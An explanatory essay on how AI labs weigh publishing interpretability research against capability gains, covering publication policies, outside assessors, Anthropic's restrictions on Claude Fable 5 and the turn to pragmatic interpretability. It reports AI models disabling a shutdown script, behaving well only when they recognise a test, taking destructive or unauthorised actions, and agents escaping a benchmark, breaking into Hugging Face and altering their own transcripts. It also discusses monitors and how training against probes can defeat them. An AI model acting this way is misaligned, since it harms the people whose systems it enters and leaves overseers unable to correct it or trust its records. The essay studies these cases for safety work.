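In practice, the weights mostly remove the groups that give poor readouts. The new lens also includes an improvement from the R-lens, a variant described on LessWrong that fixed a weakness in the original lens's early layers. The original lens became available for other people to try on Neuronpedia in July, about three months before Anthropic released the new one. The October release, like the earlier one, included the code, the trained lenses and an online demonstration.

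Anthropic also publishes some findings that reflect badly on its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. According to the interpretability analysis, the model recognises these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left this finding out, but publishing it doesn't show what else Anthropic found.

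### Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication reviews. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that generative AI papers faced a six-month embargo if the company considered them strategic, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. One said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and most of the company's rivals have built their products on it.

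The interpretability team has continued to publish. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for the open-weight Gemma 3 models. In January 2026, it published a paper on probes for Gemini, the company's main commercial model. Probes that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones, so the team designed new kinds of probes, and its findings informed those that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini. The paper is more useful to other developers than another demonstration on a small model, because it describes problems that appear only when a company uses probes in a real product.

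These releases could have come from a review process that treats interpretability leniently, or from one that delayed each paper by six months and stopped several others. An outsider couldn't tell which from the published papers alone, and would need someone at the company to describe what happened.

### OpenAI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research but make sharing safety research more important. It has since published less. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, citing both competition and safety.

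OpenAI has been more open about interpretability. When it trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 in 2024, it released its code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2, a much older model. It let people browse some of the GPT-4 features but didn't release the GPT-4 autoencoder. It later released code and small trained models from its research on weight-sparse transformers.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore publish in similar ways, despite their different rules. They publish their methods and release working tools for open-weight or small models, but outsiders can't apply the tools to the labs' best models. This gives researchers plenty to build on, but is much less useful for checking a lab's safety claims about a model that millions of people use.

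### Stricter policies at MIRI and Conjecture

Two smaller organisations tried much stricter rules. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results stayed inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. One aim was to let researchers follow an idea without worrying at every step whether it would be safe to publish. Soares later argued, for similar reasons, that interpretability results should be shared only within a trusted network.

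In 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had kept private had largely failed, and it has since turned mainly to policy and public communication. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, but it prevented other researchers from pointing out mistakes, and they still can't learn much from what went wrong.

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published a policy on hazardous information in 2022. It classified projects as public, private or secret, and limited secret information to named individuals. The policy still allowed open interpretability research, and in December 2022 Conjecture's researchers published early results on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic and others developed the method over the following year, and it became one of the field's standard tools. If Conjecture had kept the idea private, others would probably have found it anyway, since a separate group was working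 on something very similar.

### A test for individual results

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who both worked on AI safety, proposed deciding case by case. They saw no general answer to whether interpretability research should be public, because a result's effects on safety and capabilities vary so much. Their advice amounts to five questions:

1. How directly does the result help safety?
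2. Could it help capabilities, by containing an improvement, inspiring one or helping engineers test their ideas faster?
3. Who has to see it for the safety benefit to happen?
4. What is the smallest audience that includes those people? The options run from a private draft to a safety forum, a public preprint and a major conference.
5. If the answer is unclear, what does a more experienced researcher think?

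They recommend caution by default, since nobody can take back a result once it is online. They also warn that most readers of a major conference paper care more about improving models than about safety. A forum post has an audience more concerned with safety, unless the post spreads widely.

A new probe that warns when a model may be deceiving its user would directly improve safety, but every developer and auditor would need the probe to benefit. It would probably have little effect on capabilities, because a warning doesn't suggest a better architecture, though it could speed up some fine-tuning experiments. Hobbhahn and Chan consider detection methods such as probes relatively low-risk, so their test supports publishing it widely.

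Developers may train models against a public probe. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking the answers to a test. The research team could publish the method and most of its data so that outsiders can check whether it works, and keep a second probe, trained on different examples, as a held-out test.

Some interpretability findings suggest a better architecture. Hobbhahn and Chan's example is a breakthrough in understanding superposition, which is how a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. This might make models much easier to understand, but also cut the computing power transformers need by a factor of ten. The safety benefit would take years of further research, but an engineer could start testing new designs the same week. By their test, it would be better to show a draft to a few trusted people first.

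They add that the risk depends on the form the breakthrough takes. They expected a method for picking out individual concepts to help capabilities less than a deep theory of how transformers store concepts. Sparse autoencoders pick out individual concepts, and the public record so far supports this guess.

The numerical model of ratio and date shows how hard the architecture case can be. In that model, each unit of capability work costs a twentieth of a unit of safety work, because dangerous AI arrives sooner. Suppose the finding is worth 1 unit to safety and has a 5% chance of leading to a breakthrough worth 500 units to capabilities. The average effect of publishing it is

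1 − 0.05 × 500 / 20 = −0.25

Publication does slightly more harm than good on average, even though it turns out well 95% of the time. A lab that judged its past decisions by their results would usually conclude it was right to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly argue that five harmless minor papers don't show that a major one will be harmless.

Suppose instead that the researchers share the finding only with a trusted group. If this keeps half of the safety benefit and reduces the chance of the breakthrough to 1%, the average effect is

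0.5 − 0.01 × 500 / 20 = 0.25

Sharing with the group is now the better choice, but that depends almost entirely on the 5% and the 1%, and nobody knows how to estimate either. If the chance with full publication were 2%, publishing would have an average effect of 0.5 and would be the best option.

Several researchers who commented on the proposal thought it focused on the wrong decision. Neel Nanda cared more about which projects people choose than about whether they publish them. He thought that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He suggested asking whether a paper would directly help a capabilities researcher without helping anyone understand models. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, also thought it was often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish. Nanda, like Hobbhahn and Chan, wanted newcomers to worry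 less, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a real advance in capabilities.

Avoiding risky projects is sensible when people can predict what a project will find, but often they can't. The Anthropic researchers who studied induction heads were trying to explain in-context learning, and their explanation led to the architecture ideas. A team that can't predict its findings still needs a way to decide whether to publish them after the work is done.

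### What each option costs in outside checks

Interpretability needs outside checks more than many fields do, because its results are easy to overinterpret. The main options differ a great deal in who can notice such mistakes:

| Option | Who can check the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish with code and trained tools | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody can reverse the decision |
| Publish after a delay | The same people, later | Mistakes last longer |
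| Share with a trusted group | Members of the group | Newcomers and critics are left out |
| Keep secret | The lab's own staff | The public has to trust the lab |

Outsiders can check a result best when the lab publishes it in full, with enough detail to repeat the work. A paper about a closed model may give them very little to test. Releasing the same tool for an open-weight model helps a lot, though a tool that works on the open model could still fail on the closed one.

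Delaying publication does the least harm when somebody can use the time to fix a problem, such as a way to switch off a model's safeguards. A fixed six-month embargo is harder to justify for a measurement tool. It would have postponed the improvements to the Jacobian lens until 2027, leaving people with the noisier version, or none, in the meantime. It would also keep findings that could improve capabilities from competitors for only six months.

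Trusted groups are attractive because they seem to offer some checking with less risk. Lucius Bushnaq wanted the field to set them up before anyone had a dangerous result, with confidentiality agreements that could rest on honour instead of law. But when asked how such a group would work across several organisations, a supporter of the idea admitted that he mostly meant keeping results within one research group, and he had no better answer for independent researchers. Trusted groups also tend to choose members who already agree about the main risks and methods, which makes them less likely to notice an assumption that all their members share.

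Secrecy does the most harm when a lab wants to use an interpretability result to support a safety claim. A lab can keep a training trick secret and still show that it works by selling a better model. But if the lab announces that a lie detector found no deception in its new model, outsiders have no reason to be reassured unless they know how often the detector misses deception.

The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that AI scientists from several countries drew up in 2025, offers another way to decide what is safe to share. It argues that rivals can cooperate on safety research that gives no one much competitive advantage, as aircraft manufacturers do when they share safety information. Methods for verifying what a model does and standards for measuring risks are natural candidates. A deception probe fits this criterion fairly well, the natural language autoencoders less well, and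 an architecture finding badly, because a lab that shared it would give away an advantage. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because a better way to find faults in a model may well help somebody build a stronger one, whereas a better way to detect cracks in a wing doesn't teach anyone to build a faster plane.

### The publication terms for OpenAI's assessors

A lab can also let outsiders check its models without releasing them. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one is that assessors should give the company time to fix problems before publishing them.

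On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first group of assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can see training data, source code, monitoring records and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the staff responsible. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, disputes and periods for responsible disclosure.

The most detailed public terms concern Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn now leads. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking at whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules for what they can publish:

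- Apollo will publish two reports, including its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess.
- OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if this is evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.
- It can't publish something based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.
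- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose Apollo finds that one stage of training rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, and the proof is a passage of confidential training data. OpenAI could have the passage removed, but Apollo could still publish the conclusion and tell readers that the main evidence is missing. Readers couldn't check the finding, but they would know about it. Under labs' ordinary publication reviews, they wouldn't, because a paper that fails review never appears.

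The terms still give OpenAI considerable power. A conclusion is easy to dispute without its evidence, and an employee's account of a problem may be the only evidence. Apollo Research's right to describe the limits of its work is therefore very important, and Apollo calls it an essential part of the agreement.

Goodfire, the assessor most relevant to interpretability, has a different role from the others. Its researchers will analyse the insides of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work continues. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, and finding faults in training runs could also make them more capable. If the results stay mostly inside OpenAI, outsiders will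 have trouble telling how much the work improved safety and how much it improved capabilities.

The other two assessors look mainly at behaviour and at OpenAI's own tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, with findings for both OpenAI and the public.

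The pilot disappointed many safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, but he thinks the assessors are well chosen and credits OpenAI for starting it voluntarily. The first reports will show how many removals OpenAI asks for, which is a better test of the terms than their wording.

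### Limits on Claude's help with AI research

A lab that worries about speeding up its rivals can also restrict the help its models give them. Anthropic tried this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but the way it did so left some interpretability researchers unsure whether they could trust the model's help.

In the system card, Anthropic says it limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models because it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its examples of such work were building the systems that prepare and run pretraining, connecting large numbers of chips for training, and designing AI chips. Anthropic didn't include interpretability among these examples, and it wrote that the limits should leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

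The first version of the limits was invisible to users. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post, quotes the original text of the system card. Fable 5 would still answer a request rather than refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying a small amount of extra training. Steering is a standard tool of interpretability research, and here it was a way to make a model less useful to competitors.

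Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The small overall figure could hide a large effect on the few organisations involved. If they made up 0.1% of users and sent an average amount of traffic each, then

0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

of their requests would be affected. Big AI developers probably send much more than the average, which would make their share smaller.

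Safety researchers worried because much of their work resembles frontier development. Studying how features form during training requires training code, and so does building a competing model. According to the forum post, almost none of its author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, so many were very reluctant to use Fable 5. If an experiment failed, they wouldn't know whether the idea was bad or the model had given them deliberately weak code. There is no public evidence that the limits affected any interpretability project, but the secrecy made such evidence almost impossible to collect.

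One argument for hiding the limits was security. People who try to get round a safeguard often send many versions of a request and keep the ones that get through. They know at once that an attempt has failed if they see a refusal, but not if they get a slightly worse answer. But hiding the limits also prevents honest users from reporting mistakes, so the company has less information to help correct them.

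Anthropic changed its mind within about a day. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Under the revised system card of 11 June, a request that triggers the limits in Anthropic's apps goes to a Claude Opus model, and the user gets a notice. API developers normally get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have another model answer.

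This ended the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while denying this to others. The system card lists investigating a new steering direction, a task close to interpretability, among the ways Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5. An outside researcher with a similar project may well get the same help from Fable 5, because Anthropic aimed the limits at other kinds of work. But that depends on a classifier that Anthropic designed to catch too much at first and planned to refine later.

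Anthropic warned that the visible version might wrongly flag more requests while the company improved the system. This had already happened to one user who commented on the forum post. He was using Fable 5 to check possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper when the system switched him to Opus 4.8. The weaker model did the job well, and he wrote that he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

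## How the overlap shapes what labs choose to study

In 2023 Neel Nanda thought researchers should worry more about which projects they choose than about which results they publish. Two years later, his team at Google DeepMind shifted its priority from a complete account of how networks work to safety problems in current models. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in December 2026.

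The old aim of interpretability research was very ambitious. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the forum user testingthewaters (2026), quotes a 2021 paper that compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

### Google DeepMind's move to pragmatic interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives three main reasons for the team's change of direction. Models have become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying, such as noticing that they are being tested. Progress towards full reverse-engineering has disappointed the team. Most existing techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length. The team's views had been moving this way for some time. In July 2025, Nanda told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected to reverse-engineer models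 completely, but thought that recognising most of a model's concepts most of the time would still help if combined with other methods.

The team wants artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to turn out well. Each project now needs a smaller goal on the way there and a proxy task, which is a test on today's models that measures progress. One project aimed to control what a model learns when nobody can clean up its training data. Its proxy task was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several failures, the researchers developed concept ablation fine-tuning.

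The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied, and they stopped there without using any interpretability tools.

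### How sparse autoencoders did on practical tasks

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged mostly by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a given number of features. New designs improved this score, but nobody knew how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful. The team now thinks it would have learned much faster by testing autoencoders on practical tasks.

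One such task was classification. A sparse autoencoder probe works like an ordinary linear probe, but it reads the feature amounts instead of the raw activations, and all but a few of its weights are zero, so a person can see which concepts it relies on. The team's prediction that such a probe would cope better with inputs unlike its training examples was mostly wrong, though it seems plausible because the probe has fewer ways to pick up accidental patterns. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. Nguyen and colleagues found a partial exception in detecting personal information, where autoencoders seemed to make better classifiers, but not on English-only data.

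When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic reran the tests while subtracting a steering direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, which made the tests harder for it to recognise.

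Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for abstract concepts like this one. The 8% figure should be interpreted cautiously, because the direction could also have contained something that made the model behave badly. DeepMind's team doubts that it did.

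DeepMind's team lowered the priority of autoencoders because of its own work on practical tasks such as classification and unlearning, and it sees the Claude test as another illustration of the same point. It still values autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as the features that show whether a model knows anything about a particular person or place. Anthropic is still developing the method, and its June 2026 updates include a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

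DeepMind's team says it moved away from autoencoders because they weren't useful enough to justify the effort. Its stated reasons don't include the possibility that autoencoders might help someone build a stronger model.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has spent the past year moving towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda's team at DeepMind had a longer horizon. It wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially in the next two to five.

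One new priority is monitoring. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but this works less well if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes monitors that read activations directly more urgent.

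Another priority is investigating incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a badly configured test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed its own operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking", which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

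Investigators worked without these tools after OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which AI agents escaped from a security benchmark and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to fake or delete these records, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

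A word search can't show everything the investigators did, but METR also wrote that neither it nor OpenAI's researchers could still run the main model involved. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. The incident is therefore a better argument for using interpretability to explain such events than to detect them.

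Anthropic's team also studies how training generalises, meaning how it affects a model's behaviour beyond the training examples. The stated aim is to anticipate how future training will shape alignment. Lindsey also justifies the work on monitoring and incidents on safety grounds, without weighing what the results might do for Claude's capabilities. But the overlap is probably largest in the research on generalisation. If a team can predict which examples will make a model deceptive, it may also be able to predict which will make the model better at coding.

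### Research that still aims at full understanding

Other researchers still pursue the older aim. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field. The others include research on how models develop during training, models that interpret themselves, and automation.

Goodfire has recently argued that single neurons are easier to understand than people thought. Part of its evidence, as testingthewaters reports, is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, raised the loss by only 2.9%. This result helps interpretability because people have fewer neurons to explain for any given input. Basic research like this can also have capability uses. In this case, it could make models cheaper to run if engineers can tell which neurons will be weak before computing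 them.

### Whether a practical standard makes separation harder

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) says the hope behind pragmatic interpretability is to quickly develop monitoring and control tools with immediate, measurable effects. Product teams want much the same kind of tool, although they may want to control different behaviour.

Lindsey's team found a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being tested, and subtracted it so that a safety test would better show how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. One reader of DeepMind's essay asked why Anthropic didn't add the direction in the public product instead, so that the model would always act as if it were being tested and so behave well. If this didn't make the model worse at its work, the same direction would also give customers a better product. But the model would still have a tendency to misbehave,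 and could do so whenever the steering failed.

Another project began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. After a month or two, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They then asked whether keeping activations high along this direction would make the model harder to jailbreak and less prone to strange flattery without reducing its capabilities. Success would be good for safety, and a company could also advertise each of these results.

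Some projects come closer to capabilities in the narrow sense. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, supervised by DeepMind's team, studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared the reasoning model's predictions with those of the base model it was trained from. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially ones that begin with "Wait", where the model goes back to correct itself. The base model could continue such sentences fairly well, but wasn't good at starting them at the right points. So the researchers had the base model write the text, used the reasoning model only to identify when to go back, and steered the base model to do so at those points. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

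It still needed the reasoning model, so it didn't create a new ability. But a developer who knows that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has might look for a more efficient way to teach this. Improving reasoning training requires the same understanding the researchers were seeking.

There is also a good argument that the practical turn makes separation easier. Lucius Bushnaq expected large capability gains only from a deep understanding of a model's algorithm, which DeepMind's team has stopped pursuing. A probe that detects lies, or a direction that makes a model more polite, is unlikely to lead to a much better architecture. By this argument, labs have given up a small chance of a large capability gain and get regular, minor product improvements instead.

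In the earlier numerical model, such a swap could leave the average effect unchanged. A deep theory with a 1% chance of adding 500 units to capabilities adds 5 units on average, the same as a hundred product fixes that each add 0.05 units. But the fixes are much more predictable. A lab can measure the effect of each fix before deciding whether to accept it, while nobody can measure a breakthrough in advance. Many fixes may also add nothing to capabilities in the narrow sense, because a model can become more honest or polite without learning to do new tasks.

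Under the practical standard, Nanda and colleagues ask whether success on a proxy task would be real progress towards their goal and whether a simpler method would do as well, but they leave out the important question of whether that success would help capabilities more than safety. When its tool changes a model, a team could check this with little extra work by running ordinary capability tests before and after the change, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

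Critics of the practical standard worry more about its effect on understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability is expensive and that researchers now have to compete with methods that don't involve looking inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. If this is right, the standard favours tools that change a model's behaviour over explanations of it, and those tools are also the easiest to put into a product.

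Another critic, replying to DeepMind's essay, worried that demanding a plan discourages major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Someone else answered that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. According to the essay, some of the field should follow its curiosity, but too many researchers probably prefer to do so already.

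### Four kinds of project

The overlap depends heavily on how a lab uses its tools. The table gives rough judgements based on the cases so far. Containment here means using a result for safety without making models more capable.

| Project | Safety use | Capability use | Ease of containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Catches bad behaviour early | Small | Fairly easy |
| Incident investigation | Explains why a model did harm | Moderate, through repairs to training | Moderate |
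| Training intervention | Keeps a model from learning bad traits | Potentially large | Difficult |
| Architecture change | Mostly indirect | Potentially large | Very difficult |

A monitor can raise an alarm without changing the model. It has commercial value because a company that trusts its monitor may let its agents do more work unsupervised, but this changes how people use the model rather than what it can do. Keeping interpretability research apart from capability gains gets much harder if the developer uses the monitor's output as a training reward.

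An investigation starts with a failure, so its safety purpose is usually clear. The repair depends on the cause. If a model attacked a real system because it thought it was in a simulation, the developer may mainly need to change its test environments. If the model attacked because its training rewarded finishing a task by any means, the repair could also make it better at following instructions. The lab can hardly refuse to make that repair, so keeping the finding from the people who train models would defeat the purpose of the investigation.

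Training interventions are difficult to restrict to safety work because the same method can affect more than one kind of learned behavior. Concept ablation can stop a model from becoming malicious, but a developer could also use it to remove a habit that lowers a coding score. The safety and commercial uses may differ only in which concept the developer chooses.

Architecture changes are the hardest to keep separate from capabilities work, since an improved component helps with almost everything the model does. They can help safety too, as when register tokens made the attention maps of vision models cleaner. Weight-sparse transformers are easier to keep separate because they cost too much to run to be worth selling.

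### Whether labs press their interpretability teams to help capabilities

A lab that wants to favour monitoring over training interventions needs a team that is free to choose what it studies. Participants in a 2023 forum debate disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team had that freedom. One critic guessed that the company pressed the team hard for findings useful to its capabilities work. In the critic's experience, an organisation's incentives usually predict a team's behaviour better than the team's own intentions do, except when the team is very independent and mostly works remotely.

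A defender of the team thought it probably had almost complete freedom to choose its research directions. The defender would have been surprised if managers set priorities or targets based on what would help capabilities, and expected the company to influence the team mainly through its culture and hiring.

The critic's side then said that researchers want the people around them to be excited about their work, and that at an AI company those people tend to be most excited about better models. This subtler pressure could have a substantial effect even if it isn't the strongest one on the team. Another participant thought that the team would be delighted to make networks much easier to understand without making them smarter, but that Anthropic supported the research partly because it might give the company an edge in capabilities.

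All of this was guesswork from outside the team. First-hand accounts that have appeared since give little support to the claim that managers direct the work. Nanda and colleagues say they didn't change direction to prove themselves useful to Google, and that they have a lot of autonomy to pursue what they think will matter in the long run.

Employees are unlikely to say publicly that their company pushes them towards commercial work, so their word alone isn't strong evidence. But DeepMind's team also points out that Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, none of them at a company building such AI, had argued for much the same approach. Dan Hendrycks, another longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability, welcomed the change and thought the disappointing results had been foreseeable. The team's change of mind can therefore be explained without commercial pressure.

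Lindsey describes a growing need at Anthropic for interpretability to help investigate misbehaviour and catch it during training and use. In a sense this is pressure from the rest of the company, but to help with safety. It is also partly commercial, because customers don't want agents that break into other people's computers.

A subtler pressure comes from being the first to see new models. DeepMind's essay attributes much of the success of Lindsey's team, which had five people in late 2025, to good research taste and early access to new models and private training records. It also describes the team as following its curiosity. But researchers who see each new model first will naturally spend much of their time on whatever it does wrong, so the company's release schedule affects their agenda even if no manager gives an order. This pressure is very hard to detect from published work, because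 researchers may end up with the same projects whether they freely choose to fix the newest model or feel pushed to.

### Teams, research direction and tools for audits

One way labs can keep some of their research further from capabilities is to separate the people who train a model from those who check it. Anthropic's alignment team does both jobs. According to the company's *Alignment* page, the team develops methods and data for training Claude and tests whether the resulting models are honest and harmless. Anthropic also has a separate interpretability team, which can offer a second opinion on that work and has less reason to defend the training it is checking.

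Separating teams does much less to contain findings, which have to move between teams to be useful. For instance, DeepMind's team read transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Gemini 3 Pro to look for strange behaviour. It found signs of frustration and some awareness in the model of being tested. The company's safety report on the model briefly discusses this work. The people who train the next Gemini would presumably want to know about these findings too.

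Labs also choose who controls research direction. Autonomy protects a team from orders to improve the product, but the team may still choose to improve it, since a researcher can honestly believe that a better-behaved product is the best contribution to safety. A lab could ask its teams to write down, before each project starts, how they expect it to affect safety and capabilities. Comparing these forecasts with the results would show whether people can predict the overlap at all, which defenders of the one-tech-tree argument doubt.

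A lab could also reserve some tools for audits and keep them out of training, as Goodfire has proposed. No frontier lab appears to have published a list of such tools. The preference for simple methods makes this list harder to write, because a lab that relies on the same few tools for everything has few left to reserve. Probes and steering directions, for example, are among the best tools for many audits, but they also take little enough compute to use in training.

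A lab could instead keep particular data out of training, such as the prompts behind a steering direction or the examples behind a probe, while using the general method freely. This is easy to arrange but gives weaker protection, since two probes for the same concept may read nearly the same direction, and training against one could make both unreliable. The rule would also have to hold in an emergency. If a profitable model misbehaves and only a reserved tool reveals the cause, the people repairing it will have a strong reason to train with that tool.
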